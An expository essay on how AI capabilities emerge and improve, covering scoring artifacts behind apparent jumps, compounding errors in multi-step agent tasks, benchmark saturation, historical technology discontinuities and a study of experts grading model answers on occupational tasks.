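In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted published test scores for several families of models against the computing power used to train them. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On their plots, scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) scored close to zero, and the score jumped at that size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

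Forecasts based on smaller models could be badly wrong. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later did the task with the same general design and about eight times the training compute.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, however. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although two older models with 137 and 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain the difference. How suddenly an ability seems to appear also depends on what counts as one ability. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion, and about 13 times the training compute, for four and five digits. If each number of digits is treated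 as a separate test, addition improved in stages.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must write a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is about p⁵. As p rises from 60% to 80% and then 95%, the score rises from 8% to 33% and then 77%. The average number of wrong digits falls much more evenly, from 2 to 1 and then 0.25.

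Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly in larger GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required an exact match, scores jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete, the models improved smoothly with size. They also gave the models many more questions and found that even the small ones got some right. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

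Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities described as emergent in an earlier list appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the right option as most likely and none otherwise. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

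Wei and colleagues had already reported part of this in their 2022 paper. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation because it didn't explain why the scores rose when they did. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out that some abilities really appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from October, still describes the suddenness as contested.

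### Errors over many steps

The earlier thirty-step example used the same arithmetic. If a single error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. On a 50-step task, it succeeds 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step and 60% of the time at 99%.

But going from 90% to 99% means making ten times fewer errors, which takes time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the length of task that an agent completes with probability s as

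H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. So if error rates halve at a steady pace, we would expect time horizons to double at a steady pace. As the error rate per step falls from 10% to 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.6%, success on the 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. If each halving takes 3.6 months, which is the recent doubling time for horizons, success rises from 8% to 73% in about eleven months. That is quick, but it spans several model generations.

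Real success rates fall even more gently with task length. If errors simply compounded, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but it was about six times as long for Claude Opus 4.5 and about ten times as long for Opus 4.6. Two likely reasons are that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and that agents correct some of their errors.

Suppose the agent with 90% accuracy corrects nine of every ten errors. Then only 1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it finishes the 50-step task 60% of the time instead of 0.5%. If it corrects half of its errors, it finishes 8% of the time. Accuracy per step therefore doesn't predict success well unless we also know how often the agent corrects its errors. A model could also improve abruptly at long tasks by learning to check its work, without getting better at the individual steps.

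Sinha and colleagues found that errors can also make further errors more likely. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

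To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more often the model was wrong at the hundredth turn. Larger models had the same problem, and telling models to check their answers didn't completely solve it. Qwen3 models trained to reason before they answer were unaffected by the earlier mistakes.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, did over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, the longest tasks done with at least 80% accuracy were 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The compounding formula implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. Both would look perfect on a test of single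 steps, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would complete a 2,176-step task only about 2% of the time.

Adding up numbers differs greatly from office work, where there may be several right ways to proceed and an agent can often undo a mistake. But the experiment shows that a change in training method can let a model complete far longer tasks without being larger, an improvement that a forecast based only on model size would have missed.

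### Employers have thresholds too

A jump that exists only because of the scoring rule can still matter outside testing, because employers also judge some work as all or nothing. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit is no use, however many digits are right. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) respond to Schaeffer's argument that in many practical settings, the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous. A model's usefulness can then jump even if its skill improves smoothly.

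How far this goes depends on what partly correct work is worth. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study testing whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds of this kind, but a calculation shows what to look for. Suppose the $100 task from the earlier examples has fifty steps that cost $2 each when a person does them. As before, an attempt costs $3 and a check that finds every error costs $20. The table gives the average total cost when a person corrects the agent's errors.

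| Accuracy per step | One error spoils everything | Work is good up to the first error | A person can fix each error separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $122 | $105 | $33 |
| 95% | $115 | $88 | $28 |
| 98% | $87 | $61 | $25 |
| 99% | $62 | $45 | $24 |

If one error ruins the whole task, the agent is worth using only once its accuracy per step passes about 97%. It then finishes 23% of the tasks, the break-even rate from the earlier example, so people still do most of the work. If the work done before the first error is usable, 92% accuracy per step is enough. If a person can fix each error separately, the agent is worth using at 23% accuracy per step. The same improvement from 90% to 99% raises the share of tasks completed without error from 0.5% to 60%, but when errors can be fixed separately it saves the firm only $9, because the agent was already doing most of the work.

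A list of fifty customer records is like this last case, since one wrong address doesn't affect the others. In a long calculation where each result feeds into the next, everything after the first error may be unusable. A break-in to a computer network, as in AISI's Zero Energy test, is closer to all or nothing. Many documents fall between these cases. A report with two bad paragraphs is easy to repair unless the whole argument depends on them.

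The figures also assume that finding the errors costs $20 however many there are. Finding them might take $80 of a person's time if they are plausible but invented numbers, like those in the earlier experiment with freelancers. Using an agent with 90% accuracy would then cost $93 even if each error could be fixed separately, which barely saves money. Employers do have thresholds, then, but many of them come from the difficulty of checking and repairing work. Better ways of finding errors would let firms use agents sooner and make the change more gradual.

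### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

Some abilities do seem to have a threshold that isn't due to how the tests are scored. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size.

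On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems, and on these the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer, which can rise without the model's first choice changing, and they still found the threshold. Snell and colleagues likewise found that a jump on MMLU remained under this kind of scoring.

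Past the threshold, however, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell. The curve has a corner in it, not a cliff. An observer would get no warning from the scores that a model was about to leave the level of guessing, but would get some between that point and the point where the model became good enough to use. All four tests had nearly the same threshold, so several abilities may start to improve together. (The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.)

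Chance in training can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose fairly steadily with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a similar jump.

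Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, in 80 different ways and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most versions scored almost nothing because they couldn't answer in the right format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. The split also appeared in the models' loss on the questions, so the scoring rule didn't create it.

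Nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading model, so it is unclear how much luck affects which abilities such a model learns. If luck does matter, competition changes its effect on employers, because they can buy whichever model has the ability. Suppose five developers each release a model with an independent one-in-five chance of having learned a skill. The chance that at least one model has it is 67%. The skill would usually reach the market while most models still lacked it, so a forecast based on one developer's models could easily be a generation late.

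*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside models when an ability suddenly appears. It studies ten versions of each of five small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, using copies saved during training. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. All ten versions of the two largest models learned the repetition task, while some versions of the smaller models never did.

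The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model uses. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of 16 components from the copy after the jump to the copy before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that some very small abilities really do appear suddenly. But each test only required the model to choose a single token. An hour-long task requires many such abilities, and if a model learns them at different times, its performance on the whole task can improve smoothly.

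### Predicting an ability before it appears

Several experiments suggest that emergent abilities can be predicted, at least a short way ahead, although *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, calls them inherently unpredictable. Snell and colleagues relied on fine-tuning, which is extra training on a task that lets a weaker model do it. They fine-tuned early copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and measured how far each amount moved the threshold at which a model can do the task. They then extrapolated back to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, to estimate the point at which a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

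They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method worked on all four tests, but how far ahead it worked varied:

| Test | Training compute at the threshold, relative to the models used to predict it |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

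If developers increased training compute fourfold each year and nothing else changed, these leads would be between five and a half months and a little over a year. Better data or training methods would shorten them. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted scores for models trained with a thousand times more compute, but for an ability its smaller models already showed. They also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't test this because the largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion. They warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

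Forecasters can also learn from the order in which models acquire skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared this order in two model families, Amber and OLMo-2, and found rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order in one family is therefore a useful guide to what another will learn next. Tests of component skills are a less dependable guide. Models usually learned a combined task after its parts, but in 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts and in three cases before both. All three involved the same component, picking out a word's first letter, so that test may be flawed.

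Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for progress that final scores miss. They give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the text before them. Across 18 models and six difficult tests in mathematics, science and programming, the ranking of models by a combination of such measures had an average correlation of 0.81 with their actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

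Patel and colleagues also used early copies of a model to forecast its accuracy after up to 18 times as much training compute, with about half the error of other methods. They cite an earlier finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of the formulas fitted to test scores gave reliable forecasts for larger models.

The method needs only a written solution, and many firms have years of finished contracts, code and reports. They could use these to measure how close an openly available model is to doing their work, even while it fails every complete task. The method would work less well for jobs in which people write down only the result, because the model would have no intermediate steps to predict.

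## How quickly past tests were mastered

If AI usually went from failing at a kind of work to mastering it within one model generation, scores on tests of that work would jump from about 10% to about 90% with a single release. AISI's Zero Energy came close, with success rising from zero to 100% within about four months. But Zero Energy is a single task, and tests with hundreds of tasks have taken much longer to master.

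Few records cover the whole climb, because some tests started well above 10% and others haven't reached 90%. Part of the climb is enough for a rough estimate if we use the odds of success, which are the share of tasks a model completes divided by the share it fails. The odds are 1 to 9 at a score of 10% and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. If the odds grow at a steady rate, the score follows an S-shaped curve, and

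time from 10% to 90% = t · ln(81) / ln(o₂ / o₁)

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds at two dates and t is the time between them.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between | Estimated time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 71.8% in 2010 | 95.5% in 2015 | 5 years | 10 years |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 31.3% in early 2023 | 97.7% in mid-2026 | 3¼ years | 3 years |
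| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.8% in 2025 | 50% a year later | 1 year | just under 2 years |

The ImageNet scores come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. The scores for Humanity's Last Exam come from *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the website Virtual Uncle's summary of an annual survey of AI. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) reports a smaller gain from the same survey, 30% in a year. If that means 30 percentage points, the estimate rises to two years and four months.

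With a new generation every four months, even the fastest of these climbs takes about six generations. The newer climbs seem faster, but three tests of such different kinds are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives better evidence, finding that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Epoch AI warns, though, that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are hard to verify.

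### Two years of office tasks

WorkBench is closer to an ordinary job than the other two tests. It gives an agent a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, website statistics and a project board, and sets it 690 tasks such as moving a meeting or emailing a colleague. A program checks whether the records ended up as they should. In March 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in June 2026, at about $0.355 a task.

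Part of that gain came from the test. Styles and Miller corrected faulty answers and instructions, and GPT-4 scored 57% on the corrected version, so about a quarter of the apparent gain probably has nothing to do with better models. They also ran a series of OpenAI models on the corrected test:

| Model, in order of release | Tasks completed | Tasks with a harmful mistake | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
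| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.3% | 38.7% | $0.016 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% | $0.307 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 15.1% | $0.068 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.5% | 19.4% | $0.065 |
| o3 | 77.4% | 17.5% | $0.072 |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% | $0.050 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 18.1% | $0.036 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.4% | 18.8% | $0.055 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 16.8% | $0.087 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | $0.206 |

The biggest gain between neighbouring models in this list is 30 points, and most are below 11. GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5.

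Suppose a person who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to do one of these tasks, at a cost of $1. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.50 for each task it completed, so the agents were cheaper than people from early on, as the cheap-or-impossible claim predicts. But they were unreliable, and a harmful mistake, such as an email to the wrong person, may cost far more than the task is worth. If each harmful mistake costs $10 to put right, and a person redoes every failed task for $1, using GPT-5.4 costs $1.98 a task and using GPT-5.5 costs $0.65. So for a firm that used only OpenAI's models, the cost of using the agent would have fallen from about twice that of a person to about two-thirds in one step, after three years of mostly modest gains.

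That calculation assumes that the firm notices every failure at no cost and that people make no mistakes. Styles and Miller also warn that their office is simpler than a real one, where an inbox holds thousands of old messages. They add that their costs are upper limits, because providers charge less for text an agent sends repeatedly.

### Single questions

Leaderboards usually publish only average scores, which don't show whether individual tasks were mastered abruptly or gradually. If an average rises from 60% to 70%, one task in ten may have gone from never solved to always solved, or every task may have become slightly more likely to be solved.

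On WorkBench, GPT-5.5 completed about 113 more of the 690 tasks than GPT-5.4, so at least that many went from failure to success in one step. But GPT-5.1 completed about 168 fewer than GPT-5, so at least that many went from success to failure. The scores come from single runs, so each model may get some of these tasks right only some of the time.

Styles and Miller looked again at the six most common causes of failure in 2024. Current leading models no longer book the wrong calendar slot or change the wrong event, and they follow the required format for using tools. They almost never send emails to invented addresses, a mistake that came from copying the pattern name@example.com from the instructions. The other two errors are rarer than before, but models still sometimes misread data, as when Claude Opus 4.8 compared a percentage with a raw number, or fail to account for the limit of five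 results per search.

The first four look like flips, and they can affect many tasks at once. WorkBench has ten tasks from each template, so an agent that stops inventing addresses may suddenly pass whole groups of them. Faults in a test can have the same effect. Any agent that copied the message exactly as the instructions displayed it originally failed ten email tasks, because of how the test wrote line breaks. Correcting this could turn ten failures into successes without any change in the agent.

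Other evidence on single tasks is also mixed. In METR's tests, GPT-5 either consistently succeeded or consistently failed on most tasks near its time horizon, while Opus 4.6 was unreliable on most of the longest tasks it could solve. It therefore seems fairly common for AI to go from failing a single task to doing it reliably within one generation, but rare for it to do so on a whole test.

### When a test stops being useful

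Counts of saturated tests seem to show faster mastery than this, but they depend on how saturation is defined. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a test as saturated once any family of models has scored at least 80% on it. Models had reached that mark on 27 of the 52 tests it covers, including nearly all those released before 2025.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a stricter idea. A test is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can't reliably tell them apart, and they are near the highest score the test allows. Akhtar and colleagues measure this with an index between 0 and 1:

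S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between them. A test counts as saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 tests qualify. The saturated share is 43% for tests less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

But the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a high value doesn't show that models have mastered the work. If the top five models score between 27% and 30% on a 400-question test, its index is 0.96. That counts as very highly saturated, even though the models fail most of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is hard to distinguish from true saturation.

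The index also depends on how many questions a test has. If the top five models score between 85% and 90% on 400 questions, the index is 0.79. With 10,000 questions it would be 0.32, because a longer test can detect smaller differences between models. So nearly half of the tests may no longer be useful for ranking the best models, but far fewer may be solved.

### Why the record looks fast

Test designers usually aim just beyond what current models can do, because they can't measure progress with a test that every model fails or every model passes. The record of scores therefore begins when success is already near. ImageNet's contest started in 2010, and AI passed the level of an untrained person two years later. AI Impacts counts image recognition from 1998 at the latest, so by its count AI took more than 14 years to reach that level.

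A recent test of tax work may be another example. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents must investigate a client's records and find problems the client has missed. An attempt passes only if it earns 95% of the marks, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. If models pass 90% of the time in 2028, the record will show a climb of about two years. It won't include the earlier years when AI couldn't do this work at all and tax advisers had no reason to worry.

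Such tests also tend to cover a narrower range of difficulty than an occupation does, so models master them in fewer generations.

Some designers go further and discard questions that models already answer correctly, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This can make luck look like progress. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. The designers try each question once and keep the 500 or so that the model gets wrong. The model's initial score on these is zero, but it would get about half of them right if it took the test again. An equally able successor would therefore seem to have improved by about 50 percentage points.

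Developers also train their models with particular tests in mind. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes a loop in which laboratories optimise for known tests while designers write new ones with current models in mind. The questions may also have been in the models' training data. WorkBench and its answers have been public since 2024, so Styles and Miller treat its rising scores as an upper limit on real progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes such leaks from the subtler problem of training models on the same type of task as the test, which raises the score even if no question leaks.

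Keeping the questions secret doesn't seem to solve this. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, although only four of their 60 were private. Tests written by experts lasted better. Developers don't appear to be inflating the scores they publish, at least on the science test GPQA, where Epoch AI found that most reported results closely matched its own. But a model whose score is accurate can still be better at the test than at the work.

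Finally, the tests that models have mastered so far are the ones that were quickest to master. Suppose designers release ten tests on the same day, and models master five after one year and the rest after five years. Two years after release, the average time to mastery is one year for the tests mastered by then, but the average for all ten will be three. In the *Ouroboros* count, nearly all the unsolved tests were recent, and some may last much longer than earlier tests.

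Flaws in a test can also make progress look slower than it was. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rejects some correct solutions. Models can't reach 100% on such a test however good they are, so if scores rise slowly near the top, flaws in the test may be the reason.

### Steady or explosive

The same results can also look gradual or sudden depending on the scale. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Fable 5, the share of WorkBench tasks completed roughly tripled, but the odds of success rose 93-fold, from less than 1:2 to more than 42:1. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the share completed rose by about a fifth, while failures fell by three-quarters. An employer who has to check every result may care most about the share completed, while one who wants to stop checking will care more about the failures.

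METR's time horizons stretch the scale in a similar way, because steady gains in score on tasks of increasing length appear as exponential growth in the horizon. Both pictures are valid, but neither directly shows an employer how much more work AI can take over.

Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores on five well-known tests up to the end of 2025. An S-shaped curve fitted GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions in GPQA, much better than a straight line did. A straight line was the much better fit for MATH, a set of competition problems. The two shapes fitted almost equally well on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's word problems. With only seven to ten data points per test, there is too little data to tell whether progress on most of them was steady or had a burst in the middle.

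The fitted curves are also a poor guide to where scores will stop. Krakauer's curve for GPQA Diamond levels off at 92%, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. (Experts with doctorates score 65%, and skilled people from other fields score 34% even with access to the web.)

Scores on different tests tend to rise together. Among 19 models with scores on all five tests, Krakauer found that one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation. This could be because a better model makes many kinds of task feasible at once. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so a strong common factor would appear even if each ability improved at its own time. On four of the tests, the factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, though the later figure comes from only four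 models. If the fall is real, abilities have recently been improving less uniformly, and a single release is less likely to automate many different tasks.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts has studied how long AI took to cross a wider range of skill, from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. In Go, this took more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017 (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). It took an estimated 38 years in English draughts (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and 49 in chess (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*). In the video game StarCraft, AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to a high professional level (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). In limit hold 'em, a form of poker, programs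 took 18 years to go from above average to unbeatable, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts' series.

AI mastered ImageNet much more quickly. It surpassed AI Impacts' informal group of untrained volunteers in 2012 and the better of two trained annotators in 2015. However, the range was narrower, from the volunteers' median accuracy of 81% to the annotator's accuracy of about 95%.

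The medical case in the series, diabetic retinopathy, shows how long AI can stay close to experts. Doctors diagnose this eye disease from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists, who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 caught 88% but cleared only 83.5%, so it raised more than three times as many false alarms as the specialists. Google's program matched the specialists in 2016, when it caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, but these dates are twenty years apart.

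One objection to these histories is that the early evidence is poor. Go programs didn't play in human tournaments in the 1980s, so estimates of their level are partly guesswork. The results also depend on how the test is defined. Korzekwa notes that the StarCraft program compares less well with people if it isn't allowed to issue commands faster than they can.

A more serious objection is that an employer only needs AI to pass one point in the range, and that can happen fast. No program had beaten a professional Go player on equal terms before October 2015, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. People whose work required professional strength had warning in the thirty years before that only if they were watching programs beat amateurs. The older programs were also each built for one game, so we may learn little from them about general models.

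### Jumps ahead of trend

AI Impacts' other project, the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), examines how often technologies have leapt far ahead of their past progress. It measures each leap in years. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. If someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the leap is 95 years ahead of trend.

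Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 leaps that were at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, including 39 that were at least 100 years ahead. For only 14 of those 39 was the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new record plainly departed from it. Ten events produced all 14, and those events include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Neither chess programs nor AlexNet, the system that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was as much as ten years ahead, though AlexNet had only two earlier years of contest results to compare with.

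The 1919 Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a leap. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way. The record then jumped by 351 years of progress. Similarly, an AI agent could get cheaper each year while it is too unreliable to use, then enter the market far below the human price once it becomes reliable.

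A product can improve sharply on one measure without becoming much more valuable. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper at first. It found large leaps in 11 of 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. An AI model's score on a narrow test may likewise jump more than its usefulness.

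These counts exaggerate how common leaps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed discontinuous (AI Impacts, 2019). About a third of their trends contained a large and robust leap. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent count, found big leaps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that four of them (8% of the 50) would meet AI Impacts' standard, and thought even that might be too high.

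In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts concludes that a large leap is unlikely by default and that the arguments for treating advanced AI as a special case are so far unconvincing. But that default excludes cases where a measure first rises from zero, as happens when a task goes from impossible to possible.

Measuring leaps in years of progress also sets a very high bar for a technology that is already improving fast. At the recent doubling rate, a model that raised the time horizon from a working week to twenty working years would be only about three years ahead of trend, so AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity.

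## Trials graded on real work tasks

Most of the tests described so far have answers that a program can check. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead asked people who do the work to judge the answers.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, wanted to know which of two patterns AI progress follows. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, then does the same on the next set. In a rising tide, it improves steadily at a wide range of tasks at once. To find out, they examined the success–duration slope, which is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the slope is steep, each model has a narrow band of task lengths where its results are mixed, and progress moves that band towards longer tasks. If the slope is shallow, results are mixed at nearly every length.

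### Sixty thousand gradings

The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 reviewed 18,786 of them and selected 11,768 on which a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do it. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in up to 700 words.

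The graders lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that an example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person to do, and read answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits, and 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. They ended up with 60,845 gradings of 6,648 tasks.

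Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without changes. Just under half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On the fitted curve, success falls only slightly with task length, from 63% on one-hour tasks to 57% on ten-hour tasks.

The pattern was similar across most kinds of work. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal jobs to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the sample covers the paperwork but not the repairs. In half of the 22 job families, success rates fell significantly, but never steeply, as tasks got longer. Task length had no clear effect in the others.

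Larger models do better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, but the improvement from older to newer models is about the same at every task length. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

### Two slopes on one scale

METR fits the same kind of curve to its software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for each doubling of task length. Mertens and colleagues report a slope of 0.27 for each tenfold increase, which is about 3.3 doublings, so their slope is about 0.08 per doubling. Doubling a task's length therefore raises the odds of failure by about 82% on METR's tasks and 8% on those of Mertens and colleagues.

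The slope determines how many times the horizon must double before average success at a fixed task length rises from 10% to 90%:

doublings needed = ln(81) / slope = 4.39 / slope

That is a little over seven doublings on METR's average slope, or about 26 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

| Tasks and models | Slope per doubling | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Doubling time | Time from 10% to 90% |
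|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, METR's average | 0.6 | 7.3 | 3.6 months | 2.2 years |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 10.7 | 3.6 months | 3.2 years |
| Software, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 13.5 | 3.6 months | 4.1 years |
| Text tasks, best models | 0.09 | 47 | 2.7 months | 10.7 years |

The Opus 4.6 slope comes from its 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which fits METR's average of 0.6. When Mertens and colleagues refitted Kwa's data, they got a slope about half as steep. This may be because a single curve fitted to models of very different ability is flatter than the curve for any one of them. Even this lower estimate of METR's slope is about four times as steep as Mertens and colleagues' own slope.

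All of these times assume that the slope stays the same, horizons keep doubling at the same pace, and the curve is still accurate where success is rare or nearly certain. Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for a constant slope. In METR's data on 26 models, a single slope shared by all the models predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did.

The doubling time matters as much as the slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. At that pace, the same seven doublings would take about four years.

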